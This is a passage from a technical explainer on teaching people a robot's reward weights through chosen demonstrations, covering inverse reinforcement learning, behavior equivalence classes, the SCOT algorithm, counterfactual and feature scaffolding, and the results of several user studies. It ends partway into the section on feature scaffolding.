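# Teaching people a robot's reward function with demonstrations, tests and a model of the learner's beliefs

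## Teaching a person what a robot is optimizing

Many robots decide what to do by maximizing a reward, a running score that rises when the robot does what its designers want and falls when it does something they want to avoid. A robot can rarely score well on everything at once, so it makes trade-offs, and people who work near it have to guess what it will choose. Some robotics researchers have tried to teach people the reward instead. The robot shows a person a few well-chosen examples of its behavior, and the person infers the reward from them. The person may then be able to predict what the robot will do in situations the examples didn't cover.

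The usual example in this work is a robot that delivers a package across a small map with patches of mud. A bystander wants to know whether it will drive through the mud or go around. Watching for a while may not settle this, because the robot goes around when the detour is short and drives through when the detour is long. The bystander doesn't know how much extra distance the robot will travel to avoid mud.

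Other people have similar questions. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention an engineer who must certify that a delivery robot balances efficiency against safety, and the owner of a robot vacuum who wonders how cluttered an area must be before the robot avoids it. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, adds a driver guessing whether the autonomous car slightly ahead will merge into a crowded lane. All three people know what the machine is for, but not how much of one thing it will give up to get another.

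### What the robot maximizes

Roboticists usually describe such a robot with a Markov decision process. It lists the states the robot can be in (which square it occupies, whether it has the package), the actions it can take, the state each action leads to, the states it may start from, and the reward for each step. It also includes a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, but the sums below ignore it. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the robot follows the policy that earns the highest total reward.

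The delivery map is tiny. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, gives it as a grid of four squares by three, on which the robot can move up, down, left or right, pick up the package and drop it. The reward counts three things, its reward features, and multiplies each by a weight:

$$R = w_{\text{mud}}\,\phi_{\text{mud}} + w_{\text{recharge}}\,\phi_{\text{recharge}} + w_{\text{action}}\,\phi_{\text{action}}$$

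Each $\phi$ is 1 if the step in question involves that feature and 0 if it doesn't. (Narayan's version also rewards the delivery itself. Every path worth comparing ends in a delivery, so that reward cancels out.)

| Reward feature | Weight | Weight after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Moving out of mud | −3 | −0.64 |
| Recharging the battery | +3.5 | +0.74 |
| Taking an action | −1 | −0.21 |

The right-hand column shows the weights after rescaling. Multiplying all three weights by ten doesn't change the robot's behavior, because the path that scored best still does. This means that people can infer only the ratios between the weights from behavior, not their absolute size. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the three weights as an arrow in space and fix its length at one, which here means dividing each weight by $\sqrt{3^2 + 3.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 4.72$. Fixing the length also rules out a reward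 with all weights at zero, which would make every path equally good and so fit any behavior.

The unscaled numbers are easier to think with. A patch of mud reduces the reward as much as three actions do. Any two routes between the same two squares of a grid differ by an even number of moves, so a detour always adds an even number of actions. The robot will take a detour of two actions, but not four, to avoid one patch of mud or to recharge. If the charger lies behind a patch of mud, the robot drives through the mud to reach it when the trip adds no actions (3.5 − 3 leaves a gain of 0.5), but not when the trip adds two. Someone who had only watched the robot near mud could hardly guess how it behaves when the charger lies behind mud.

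The reason to teach the weights rather than the policy is that the policy changes with the map. If one patch of mud moves, the robot may have to plan a different route, but the weights stay the same. Lee's thesis uses "domain" for a family of maps with the same reward, actions and discount factor. A person who knows the weights can in principle predict the robot's behavior on every map in the domain.

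### What two paths reveal about mud

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the robot's planning. It starts from observed behavior and works out which weights would explain it. If the robot took one path when another was available, the path it took must score at least as well under the robot's own weights. Two scenes from the papers by Lee and colleagues show how much these comparisons reveal, and the algebra can be done by hand.

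**The short detour.** One patch of mud lies on the direct route. That route takes some number of actions, say $n$, and the way around takes $n + 2$. The robot goes around. So

$$(n+2)\,w_{\text{action}} \;\ge\; n\,w_{\text{action}} + w_{\text{mud}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_{\text{mud}} \le 2\,w_{\text{action}}.$$

Both weights are negative, so the inequality means that mud costs at least as much as two actions.

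**The long detour.** Now there are two patches of mud, and the way around them takes four extra actions. Someone who has just watched the robot avoid mud may well expect it to do so again. It drives straight on. So

$$n\,w_{\text{action}} + w_{\text{mud}} \;\ge\; (n+4)\,w_{\text{action}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_{\text{mud}} \ge 4\,w_{\text{action}},$$

and mud costs at most as much as four actions. (Although the scene has two patches, the direct route can incur the mud penalty only once. Two penalties would come to 6, against 4 for the detour, and the robot would have gone around.)

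Together, the two scenes narrow the mud penalty to between two and four actions, and the true value is three. Neither scene includes a charger, so the recharge weight could still have any value.

The long detour puts a lower bound on the weight of mud. Because the weight is negative, this is an upper bound on the cost. The signs cause some confusion in the literature, and *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) describes the detour as putting a lower bound on the cost.

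The long-detour scene also shows why copying isn't enough. In imitation learning, the learner picks up the behavior directly, without working out the reward behind it. A person who learned "it goes around mud" from the short detour would get the long detour wrong, and a person who memorized both scenes would have no principled way to predict what the robot does on a third map with a charger in it. A person who learned the reward weights could work out the robot's path in all three cases.

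Each inequality depends on which path the robot's path is compared with. A counterfactual is the path a learner would have expected the robot to take, based on their current beliefs. In the long-detour scene, the counterfactual is the four-action detour, and the learner learns from the difference between that detour and what the robot did.

### How much doubt is left

The same comparison works for any number of features. Count up what each path collects: so many muddy squares, so many recharges, so many actions. Call the list of counts $\mu$. If the robot's path has counts $\mu_{\text{robot}}$ and the alternative has $\mu_{\text{other}}$, then the weights $\mathbf{w}$ must satisfy

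$$\mathbf{w}^\top(\mu_{\text{robot}} - \mu_{\text{other}}) \ge 0.$$

The difference in counts (mud, recharge, action) is $(-1, 0, 2)$ for the short detour, which gives the inequality above. For the long detour, it is $(1, 0, -4)$.

An inequality of this kind is a constraint. A demonstration's behavior equivalence class (BEC) is the set of all weights that satisfy its constraints, so the robot's behavior would still have been the best available under any of them. Nobody who sees only that demonstration can tell which of these weights the robot is using.

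Every candidate set of weights has length one, so the candidates cover the surface of a sphere. Each constraint is a flat cut through the sphere's center that discards exactly half of the surface. The BEC is the patch that remains after all the cuts, and Lee and colleagues use its area to measure how much an ideal learner still doesn't know. A demonstration is more informative if it leaves a smaller patch.

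Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, assume from the start that the learner believes each action reduces the reward, because people tend to expect a robot to take the shortest path. This assumption removes half the sphere before the learner sees the two mud scenes. The short detour then reduces the remaining area to about 7.4 percent of the whole surface, and the long detour reduces it to about 3.5 percent. The area left is shaped like an orange segment about 12.5 degrees wide, and it runs from one pole to the other because nothing has yet constrained the recharge weight.

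Area measures uncertainty about the weights, which is slightly different from errors in predicting the robot's behavior. Suppose one person thinks a patch of mud is as bad as 2.1 extra actions and another thinks it is as bad as 3.9. Both will make the same correct prediction whenever the robot must choose between one patch of mud and a detour, because detours add an even number of actions and both values lie between two and four. Reducing the segment's width further would do little to improve predictions in such cases. Uncertainty about recharging, however, would cause errors on the first map with a charger.

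A reward is easier to teach when it is broken into pieces small enough to show one at a time. Education researchers call a single concept, fact or skill a knowledge component if a student's performance on related tasks can reveal it. In the robot work, each knowledge component is one constraint on the reward, such as that the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for an action, or that it is at most four times that penalty. A teacher can then design a lesson around one constraint and test whether the person learned it.

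### Scoring a prediction

In these studies, learners show what they have learned by drawing the path they think the robot would take on a map that was not among the demonstrations. They don't have to state the weights. People can also learn from taking such tests, an effect well known in education research. The maps hide what the objects are. Narayan's participants, for instance, saw yellow squares in place of mud and green hexagons in place of chargers, so that they would rely on the lesson rather than on everyday opinions about mud.

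There are two ways to score the drawing. The simpler one, which Lee and colleagues used in 2022, counts the drawing as right if the robot could have taken that path and wrong otherwise. The 2024 study by Lee and colleagues instead used regret, which is the reward of the robot's best path minus the reward of the path the learner drew. A perfect prediction has a regret of zero, and larger numbers are worse.

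Suppose a learner is given a map like the long-detour scene and sends the robot around the mud. The robot's own path takes $n$ actions and incurs one mud penalty, for a score of $-(n+3)$. The learner's path scores $-(n+4)$. The regret is 1, or 0.21 once the weights are scaled. A learner who makes the opposite mistake, and drives through mud that a two-action detour would have avoided, scores $-(n+3)$ instead of the robot's $-(n+2)$, so the scaled regret is again 0.21.

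On a map where a clean route is exactly as long as the muddy one, a learner who picks the muddy route has a regret equal to the whole mud penalty, 3, which scales to 0.64. Lee's thesis gives the same figure for an example of wrongly going through mud.

Right-or-wrong marking counts all three errors equally, but the pointless trip through mud has three times the regret of either misjudged detour. A teaching method could therefore lower average regret considerably by correcting large errors while leaving people just as unsure about close choices. Right-or-wrong marking could miss an improvement in which people made just as many errors but smaller ones. Comparing results between studies therefore requires knowing which score each one used.

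Lee also considered dividing regret by the reward of the best path. On two maps where the muddy mistake has a regret of 0.64, the divided values are 0.60 and 0.43 because one map's best path is longer than the other's. Lee kept plain regret, arguing that the same misunderstanding should count equally wherever it occurs.

### What the schemes take for granted

The studies by Lee and colleagues share a set of assumptions about the learner, and some are stronger than they look.

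The learner knows everything about the robot's world, including which features count, except the weights. Before the lesson, participants read which features the reward contains, and they then had to work out from the demonstrations how much each one mattered. A bystander on a real pavement is not told the features and may not suspect that battery level affects the robot's route.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, which still allows a wide range of rewards because a feature can be any function of the situation. But Lee designed the methods for rewards that split cleanly into separate features with a plain meaning, such as mud and steps. Lee and colleagues point out that a feature such as a car's "aggressiveness" would be much harder to define.

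The teaching schemes assume that a person watches the demonstrations, infers weights by something like IRL, and plans with those weights to predict what the robot will do on a new map. The 2022 study modeled the inference as exact, so that each constraint permanently rules out half the sphere. Later work relaxes this assumption. Simmons's 2025 slides, *Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the person as "an imperfect IRL learner". Cognitive scientists have found that people often interpret each other's behavior in roughly this way, though not all participants in these teaching studies seemed to.

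When a learner answers a test wrongly, their planning is as suspect as their inference. A learner may have the weights about right and still miscount the squares. The resulting answer looks the same as one caused by a wrong belief about mud, so a teaching scheme that treats every error as evidence about beliefs will try to correct a belief that was fine. Planning is also the reason Lee and colleagues give for not having the robot just announce its three numbers. Someone who knows that mud reduces the reward by 3 and an action reduces it by 1 must still find the best route on a cluttered map, which presumably gets harder as features multiply.

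### Pacing the lessons

A perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learner needs very few demonstrations and can take them in any order. Because order affects how people learn, the robotics researchers took two ideas from the education literature.

Scaffolding is help that a teacher gives a student with a task the student can't yet manage alone. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described it in 1976, and one technique they identified was reducing the number of things a student has to handle at once. For the delivery robot, that might mean starting with maps that involve only mud and distance, then maps with only chargers and distance, and finally maps with all three. It can also mean starting with demonstrations that rule out only a little of the sphere and working up to ones that narrow it down further, on the theory that a more informative demonstration takes more effort to understand.

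The zone of proximal development is the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the tasks a student can't do alone but can do with the right support. On this view, students learn best when working on such tasks. Teachers sometimes call this the "Goldilocks" zone. According to Lee's thesis, the language app Duolingo aims for questions that a user has an 81 percent chance of answering correctly. Lee applies the idea to what the learner expects the robot to do. A demonstration should differ from that expectation enough to teach the learner something, but not so much that they can't reconcile it with their existing beliefs in a single step.

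The mud scenes show why the choice of demonstrations should depend on the learner's current beliefs. Suppose a newcomer believes only that actions reduce the reward, and all the weights compatible with that belief are equally likely. The robot would make the four-action detour under only 8 percent of those weights, so the newcomer largely expects it to drive straight through the mud and learns little from seeing it do so. If the newcomer sees the short detour first, the share rises to 53 percent, and the drive through the mud then contradicts about half of the weights the newcomer still considers possible. An ideal reasoner ends up with the same 3.5 percent of the sphere in either order. For people, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2023) report in *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency* that highly informative examples were hard to understand at the very start.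 They suggest much the same reason, that beginners were unlikely to have in mind the alternative path that makes such an example informative.

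## Fixed sets of demonstrations, 2012 to 2021

In the earliest schemes, a program chose all the demonstrations before the lesson began, and every learner saw the same ones. In this approach, called machine teaching, the program starts with the true weights of the robot's reward function and a model of how the learner draws conclusions. It then searches for a small set of demonstrations that would lead the modeled learner to those weights. How well the set teaches depends on how accurately the model describes the learner, and the first models described software rather than people.

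(Another family of methods does without a learner model and shows the moments when the robot's choice matters most, for instance when its best action is far better than its worst. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) objects that these methods ignore what the person already believes.)

### Shrinking the space of weights

Until 2012, research on choosing examples for a learner dealt with classification, where each example is one item with one label. Cakmak and Lopes extended it to tasks in which one decision leads to the next in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (2012). Their learner does exact IRL and discards any weights that violate a constraint.

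To measure how much this learner still doesn't know, the algorithm draws many random sets of weights from a box of allowed values and counts how many survive. For a set of demonstrations $D$ and $N$ random draws, the remaining uncertainty is

$$U(D) = \frac{\text{number of draws that satisfy every constraint from } D}{N}.$$

The algorithm computes the robot's path from each possible starting square and adds the path that would reduce $U$ the most to the set. It repeats this until $U$ falls below a chosen threshold. The resulting set isn't always the best one, but if the robot's policy is deterministic, it removes at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, as much uncertainty as the best set of the same size would.

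The algorithm tends to start its demonstrations where the robot faces a close decision. On one test map, the robot can reach its goal by a short road over dark ground or a long road over light ground, and crossing dark ground uses ten times as much battery. One demonstration is enough on this map. It starts near the point where the two roads are about equally good, and the robot takes the long one. On a map with two goals, one demonstration is too few, because a learner could explain a trip to one goal as an attempt to avoid the other.

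In simulation, a learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations from random starting squares as from chosen ones to do equally well on the one-goal tasks, and about 8 times as many on the two-goal tasks.

Cakmak and Lopes also ran a study in which 80 people acted as teachers and picked demonstrations for a robot learner. Of the 40 who got no advice, 5 picked an optimal set. The other 40 read that a path is more informative when the alternatives near its start are also good options, and 17 of them picked an optimal set. So people don't naturally choose very informative examples, although a short hint helps. The study didn't test whether people can learn from such examples.

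### Covering every constraint

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found several problems with measuring uncertainty by volume. The stopping threshold needs tuning for every new map. If it is too low, the algorithm never stops, and if it is too high, the algorithm stops before the learner can reproduce the robot's behavior. The algorithm can also stop too early when two actions are equally good and the robot demonstrates both. The two constraints then force an exact equality, so the remaining weights form a flat sheet with no volume, and the algorithm measures zero uncertainty even if the learner still knows very little. Random sampling also becomes unreliable when there are many features.

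Their alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), uses the behavior equivalence class (BEC) of the robot's whole policy rather than of a single demonstration. A learner whose estimate of the reward falls anywhere in this class will behave as well as the robot does, leaving aside a reward that is the same everywhere. The size of the class therefore doesn't matter, and SCOT doesn't measure its volume. The teacher only has to show demonstrations whose constraints together define the class's boundary.

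SCOT does this in five steps:

1. Compute the robot's best policy from the true weights. For every action in every state, compute the feature counts that would follow if the robot took that action and then went back to its best policy.
2. Turn each comparison between a best action and another action into a constraint. Together these constraints define the policy's BEC.
3. Delete every constraint that already follows from the others, using linear programming.
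4. Generate the robot's path from each possible starting state and list the constraints that the path reveals.
5. Choose the path that covers the most constraints still on the list, cross those off, and repeat until the list is empty.

The delivery map with mud and chargers shows what the third step does. Let $m$ be the cost of a patch of mud and $r$ the value of a recharge, both measured in actions. The trade-offs already worked out for that map amount to six constraints:

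$$m \ge 2,\quad m \le 4,\quad r \ge 2,\quad r \le 4,\quad r \ge m,\quad r \le m + 2.$$

If the maps allowed only these comparisons, half would be redundant. Since $r$ is at least $m$ and $m$ is at least 2, $r$ is at least 2. Since $m$ is at most $r$ and $r$ is at most 4, $m$ is at most 4. Since $r$ is at most 4 and $m + 2$ is at least 4, $r$ is at most $m + 2$. SCOT would keep only $m \ge 2$, $r \le 4$ and $r \ge m$.

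SCOT would never choose the long-detour scene, in which the robot drives straight through the mud, because it teaches only that $m \le 4$, and a perfect reasoner can work this out from two demonstrations about chargers. Most people would probably rather see the robot drive through the mud than work it out that way.

Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state. A software learner then inferred the weights, and the researchers counted the states in which its policy chose a wrong action.

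| Method | Demonstrations chosen | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1,621 seconds |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method chose fewer demonstrations because it stopped too early. SCOT continues until its demonstrations cover every constraint. Brown and Niekum give it the same $1 - 1/e$ guarantee, but that guarantee usually applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. When the set must cover everything, greedy selection like SCOT's can use more demonstrations than necessary, by a factor that grows slowly with the number of constraints.

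They also tried a learner that assumes its teacher chose the examples well. If the teacher could have shown a more informative path and didn't, this learner treats the omission as evidence about the reward. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster from SCOT's demonstrations than an ordinary Bayesian learner did. People who know they are being taught may reason similarly, which the exact IRL model leaves out.

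### Learners who judge by eye

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the first of these methods to teach people. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, they wanted passengers to be able to predict how an autonomous car would drive. They doubted that people do exact IRL, since a person often can't tell the best path from one that is very slightly worse.

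Their modeled learner starts with many candidate sets of weights and updates the probability of each one with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\mathbf{w} \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \;\propto\; P(\mathbf{w}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \mathbf{w}).$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the path the car took in example $i$. An exact learner sets $P(\xi_i \mid \mathbf{w})$ to 1 if that path is the best one under the candidate weights and to 0 otherwise. The approximate learners instead use the difference $d$ between the path the car took and the path it would have taken under those weights. One version discards a candidate unless $d$ is below some tolerance. The other keeps every candidate but multiplies its probability by $e^{-\lambda d}$, so a larger difference lowers the probability more.

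Huang and colleagues tried three ways of measuring $d$: the difference in reward, the average physical distance between the two paths, and whether the paths follow the same broad strategy (for example, merging in front of another car rather than behind it). Broad strategies either match or don't, so the two versions are identical for that measure, leaving five approximate models. They partly guessed the tolerance, choosing values under which the modeled learner would benefit from seeing several examples, on the grounds that people do.

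The simulated road had three lanes and one other car. The reward had five features, including distance to the other car, acceleration and turning. For each learner model, a greedy search of 21,216 traffic scenes selected up to ten that most raised the probability the learner assigned to the true weights. One scene was enough for the exact model, because every wrong candidate set of weights would have produced a path at least slightly different from the car's.

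The study recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After seeing the examples, each person took six tests. In each test, they picked which of four possible paths best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each test was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

The best learner model measured physical distance and discarded candidates beyond the tolerance. People taught with its examples scored significantly higher than people taught with the exact model's single example ($p = 0.025$). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. Huang and colleagues chose the best model after seeing the scores, so the $p$-value makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. People taught with the best model also saw more examples, but across all conditions the number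 of examples had almost no correlation with performance ($r = 0.03$).

A follow-up tested whether choosing the examples helped. The 28 participants with usable data watched the car in eight random scenes. The best model's examples did better than the random ones, but not significantly ($p = 0.23$), and the exact model's example seemed to do worse than random.

Huang and colleagues then noticed that people did well on tests of a strategy they had already seen, but did worse after seeing only the opposite strategy than after seeing neither. For example, someone who had watched the car cut in front of others tended to expect it to cut in every time. The researchers added examples until every strategy appeared at least once, and tested this with 53 more usable participants. With full coverage, the best model did significantly better than random scenes ($p = 0.049$), but adding full coverage to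 random scenes did not significantly improve results ($p = 0.159$).

This is weak evidence that a well-chosen fixed set can beat ordinary observation, and the improvement depended on a coverage rule that had nothing to do with IRL. In the journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (2019), Huang, Held and colleagues concluded that their candidate models didn't fully capture how people extrapolate, and proposed a stronger one. Lee points out another weakness of the approach, which is that the true weights have to be among the initial candidates because the learner never considers new ones.

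### Adapting SCOT to people

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lee, Admoni and Simmons kept exact IRL as the model of the learner but changed how they presented the demonstrations. They suspected that SCOT's few, dense examples contained the right information in a form that people couldn't absorb, so their algorithm surrounds those examples with easier ones.

The algorithm first runs SCOT. If the lesson has room for more demonstrations, it sorts the remaining candidates by BEC area. The researchers assumed that a demonstration with a large area, which rules out little, would also be easy to understand. The delivery task alone had 25,600 possible demonstrations. The algorithm uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the remaining candidates into twice as many groups as there are places left. It then picks from every other group so that neighboring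 demonstrations differ clearly in area. With three places left, it forms six groups and picks demonstrations of low, medium and high information from three of them.

The algorithm draws a random pool of candidates from each of these groups. It finds the scenes that differ by the fewest objects from the demonstration it has just chosen, then takes the simplest of them, which in the delivery task means the one with the fewest patches of mud. Ideally, two consecutive scenes differ by only one patch of mud and the robot changes its route because of it, so the learner can see what caused the change.

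The algorithm chooses the demonstrations from hardest to easiest, then reverses the list. SCOT's own examples always come last, even though some of them have a large BEC area. Each supplies part of the final boundary, and showing one early could make a later, easier demonstration redundant.

The researchers tested the algorithm with 162 people recruited online, divided into nine groups of 18. Everyone saw three grid worlds with the objects disguised as colored shapes. In the delivery task, which had no charger in this version, the reward was 26 for dropping off the package, −3 for entering mud and −1 for each action. In the second task, the robot chose between two goals with different rewards. In the third, it could pick up a skateboard, which reduced the penalty for each later action. The robot could also quit immediately if the penalties for finishing the task would exceed the reward.

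Participants first practiced with a live reward counter. For each task they watched the demonstrations, rated them, and then drew the robot's path on six new maps, two each of low, medium and high difficulty. The researchers scored each answer as right or wrong rather than by regret.

### More information, no more learning

The first study, with 54 people, varied only how informative the demonstrations were. One group saw SCOT's maximally informative set, and the other two saw the same number of demonstrations with medium or low information. Each set had two demonstrations for the delivery and skateboard tasks and three for the two-goal task.

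The SCOT group got 61 percent of the tests right, the medium group 65 percent and the low group 67 percent. The differences weren't significant ($p = 0.30$). With only 18 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from SCOT, but the SCOT group had the lowest average. People gave lower informativeness ratings to demonstrations that were more informative by the BEC measure ($p = 0.04$).

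The second study, with 108 people, used five demonstrations per task, always ending with SCOT's. One group saw demonstrations ordered from easy to hard, another saw them ordered from hard to easy, and a third saw only hard ones. Half of each group saw scenes chosen to be simple and similar, and the other half saw ones chosen to be cluttered and dissimilar.

Overall, the arrangement made no difference ($p = 0.98$). People given easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy lessons got 89 percent correct on the easy tests and 69 percent on the medium ones. Those who saw only hard examples got 85 and 62 percent, which was not significantly lower. On the hard tests they did better, getting 46 percent correct compared with 34 percent for the easy-to-hard group ($p = 0.05$). The researchers had predicted the opposite.

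Clearer scenes raised the share of correct answers on the hard tests from 31 to 45 percent ($p < 0.001$) but had no detectable effect on the easy and medium tests. Oddly, people who saw the clearer scenes also reported more mental effort and more puzzlement.

Both improvements on hard tests came mostly from the skateboard task, the only one of the three that showed significant differences when Lee later analyzed them separately. On that task, hard examples led to 61 percent correct on the hard tests, against 39 percent for the easy-to-hard lesson, and clearer scenes led to 62 percent against 33 percent. It is therefore unclear whether either result would hold on a different kind of map.

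### What makes a prediction hard

The researchers also used BEC area as a measure of difficulty when they chose the tests. If the robot's path on a new map has a large BEC area, many different weights would produce that path, so a learner with only a rough idea of the weights can still draw it correctly. If the area is small, the learner's idea of the weights has to be nearly right.

Across both studies, people got 89 percent of the low-difficulty tests right, 68 percent of the medium ones and 36 percent of the hard ones. All three differences were significant ($p < 0.001$). People were also less confident on harder tests, with a correlation of −0.40 between difficulty and confidence.

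BEC area can rank test questions by difficulty for learners in general, so a teacher can use it to assemble graded tests. But the first study suggests that it doesn't measure how much a demonstration teaches. Hard tests may also be hard for reasons other than the accurate beliefs they demand. Lee, Admoni and Simmons note that the best path on a hard test often depended on adding up rewards exactly, so a learner who had the weights roughly right could still get it wrong.

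The measure also failed in one known case. When the robot quits at once, its behavior usually yields a single constraint and leaves half the sphere, so it should be very easy to predict, but people in pilot runs found it hard. Lee's thesis suggests that they were looking for the best way to finish the job and did not consider whether it was worth finishing. The researchers took such problems into account when they screened the pool of tests by hand, so the drop from 89 to 36 percent comes from a screened set of questions. Later studies removed the quitting action.

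### Why people didn't learn like perfect reasoners

An exact IRL learner who also planned without mistakes would have answered every test in the second study correctly, because all the lessons included SCOT's full set. The order wouldn't have mattered to such a learner, and it didn't matter to people either, but no group averaged more than 50 percent on the hard tests. This model of the learner fit the first study even less well, because the SCOT group should have had a clear advantage and had none.

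Lee, Admoni and Simmons suggest, among other explanations, that two or three demonstrations were too few. A perfect reasoner gains nothing from an example that repeats a known fact, but a person may need the repetition. But five demonstrations weren't enough either. Huang and colleagues had also found no link between the number of examples and performance in the driving task, so more examples may help only if they are the right ones.

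The researchers also suspected that the algorithm compared the robot's path with the wrong alternatives. It generates them by changing one action and then returning to the robot's best policy. In the long-detour scene, this gives paths in which the robot steps aside and then goes back to driving through the mud. A person is more likely to be thinking of the complete detour. If the algorithm uses comparisons that never occur to the learner, its estimate of what the learner gets from a demonstration will be wrong, and so will an easy-to-hard order based on that estimate. This may be why reversing the order changed so little. (The group's next study drew the alternatives from the learner's own presumed beliefs.)

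Memory was a simpler problem. Participants couldn't rewatch earlier demonstrations because the researchers wanted to control the order. When two scenes differed by one object, some people thought they had seen the same scene twice with different outcomes. One was puzzled that the triangle, which stood for the robot, had quit in one scene and carried on in the next "even though it was the same". This could explain why the clearer scenes improved people's answers but also left them more puzzled. Later studies let participants go back to earlier demonstrations. People also have limited time and attention, and may make only a rough inference, while the model assumes an exact one.

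Some participants may not have been inferring weights. People who saw a mix of easy and hard examples tended to do better on easy and medium tests, and people who saw only hard examples did better on hard tests. Copying would explain this, since the hard examples looked more like the hard tests. Some participants' written comments also suggested that they were memorizing patterns.

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) had already found in simulations that examples chosen for a learner that infers rewards usually worked poorly for a learner that copies behaviour, and vice versa. In a study with 147 people, they found that people reasoned differently in different settings, and that matching the examples to the kind of reasoning could improve predictions. A teacher who commits to one set in advance therefore has to guess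 which kind of learner will see it.

The demonstrations also tended to reveal several weights at once. Lee, Admoni and Simmons thought this could be too much to process and proposed teaching one weight at a time. The algorithm also treated the learner as knowing nothing at every step, so it rated the second showing of a demonstration as highly as the first. While screening the lessons by hand, the researchers noticed that two demonstrations with the same BEC area could differ in difficulty, depending on whether the robot did what a viewer would expect by that point in the lesson.

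## One reward feature at a time, and what the learner expects to see: the 2022 study

In their next study, Lee and colleagues had the teaching program estimate what the learner believed at each point in the lesson. The program predicted what someone with those beliefs would expect the robot to do, then looked for a demonstration in which the robot did something else. They called this counterfactual scaffolding. They also tried feature scaffolding, which hides some of the reward features at first so that early demonstrations compare only two features. Both methods still produced a fixed set of demonstrations, because the program tracked the beliefs of a modeled learner and never checked what the person watching believed.

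### The path a learner expects

The 2021 algorithm generated its alternatives as standard IRL does, by changing one action at a time. In the long-detour scene, these alternatives incur the same mud penalty as the robot's own path, so the comparison shows at most that actions reduce the reward, which the modeled learner already believes. These comparisons therefore make the scene look uninformative, but seeing it would correct anyone who expected the robot to go all the way around.

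The method can also overestimate how much people infer. According to Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on explanation, people who want something explained usually have only a few alternatives in mind, so a program that tries every action at every square will count conclusions they never drew.

Many one-action alternatives also make no sense as expectations. A person's expectation may be wrong, but it probably follows from some reward function, and no set of weights in the delivery task would lead the robot to avoid mud and then drive through it a moment later.

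Changing two or three actions at a time would fix this but take much more computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of changes. In *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper that set out the methods before the study, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) add that many of these paths give only looser constraints than the one-action paths.

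Counterfactual scaffolding starts from the learner's possible beliefs instead. If a learner holds the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, the program plans the best path under $\mathbf{w}_i$ and compares the robot's path with it:

$$\mathbf{w}^\top(\mu_{\text{robot}} - \mu_{\text{expected under } \mathbf{w}_i}) \ge 0.$$

In the long-detour scene, a learner who thinks the penalty for mud equals that of five actions expects the robot to take the full detour. When the robot drives straight on instead, the learner finds out that the penalty is at most that of four actions. A learner who thought it equaled that of one action already expected the robot to drive straight on, so they learn nothing new.

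### Choosing the next demonstration

The algorithm builds the lesson one demonstration at a time:

1. Start with a region $B$ of the sphere that contains all the weights the learner might hold. In the study, this was the half on which actions reduce the reward.
2. Draw a sample of weights from $B$.
3. For every demonstration the robot could give and every sampled set of weights, plan the path that a learner with those weights would expect. Turn the difference from the robot's path into a constraint.
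4. For each demonstration, collect the constraints from all the sampled weights and measure how much of $B$ satisfies them.
5. Choose the demonstration with the largest gain, which is the area of $B$ before the demonstration divided by the area left after it. If several do equally well, take a simple scene that looks like the previous one.
6. Replace $B$ with the smaller region, take the chosen demonstration out of the pool and go back to step 2. Stop when no demonstration makes $B$ any smaller.

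If the two mud scenes were the only candidates, the short detour would come first. It cuts the newcomer's half of the sphere to 7.4 percent of the whole, a gain of 6.8, while the long detour's gain is only 1.1. Once the learner has seen the short detour, the long detour's gain rises to 2.1.

The sample has to cover the region well. Only about 8 percent of a newcomer's possible weights predict the four-action detour, so ten random draws would miss all of them more than 40 percent of the time, and the program would wrongly conclude that the long detour teaches nothing. The workshop paper suggests an algorithm that spreads the samples evenly. If a learner's weights make several paths equally good, the program assumes the learner expects the one that scores best under the robot's true weights.

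The workshop paper measured gain by subtracting the areas rather than dividing them. Lee says the difference didn't capture information gain well when the learner was much less sure of some weights than others. Both measures must give the same best demonstration, since each is highest for the one that leaves the smallest area. They can give different results when the program looks for a demonstration with, say, 70 percent of the largest gain, as it did in part of the study.

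A person watching a demonstration compares it with one expected path, or perhaps a few, but step 4 counts the learner as having learned the constraints from every sampled belief. This does no harm in the long-detour scene, where there is only one thing to learn about mud. But in a scene with mud and a charger, the model may record three new facts when the viewer noticed one.

The procedure also chooses the demonstration with the largest gain every time, and none of its six steps limits the gain of early demonstrations. In the mud example, the first demonstration has a much larger gain than the second. Lee and colleagues describe the lesson as growing more informative as it goes on, which is true in the sense that the learner's region keeps shrinking.

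### Hiding features

Feature scaffolding makes the early steps smaller. The delivery lesson covers mud and actions first, then recharging and actions, and finally all three features.

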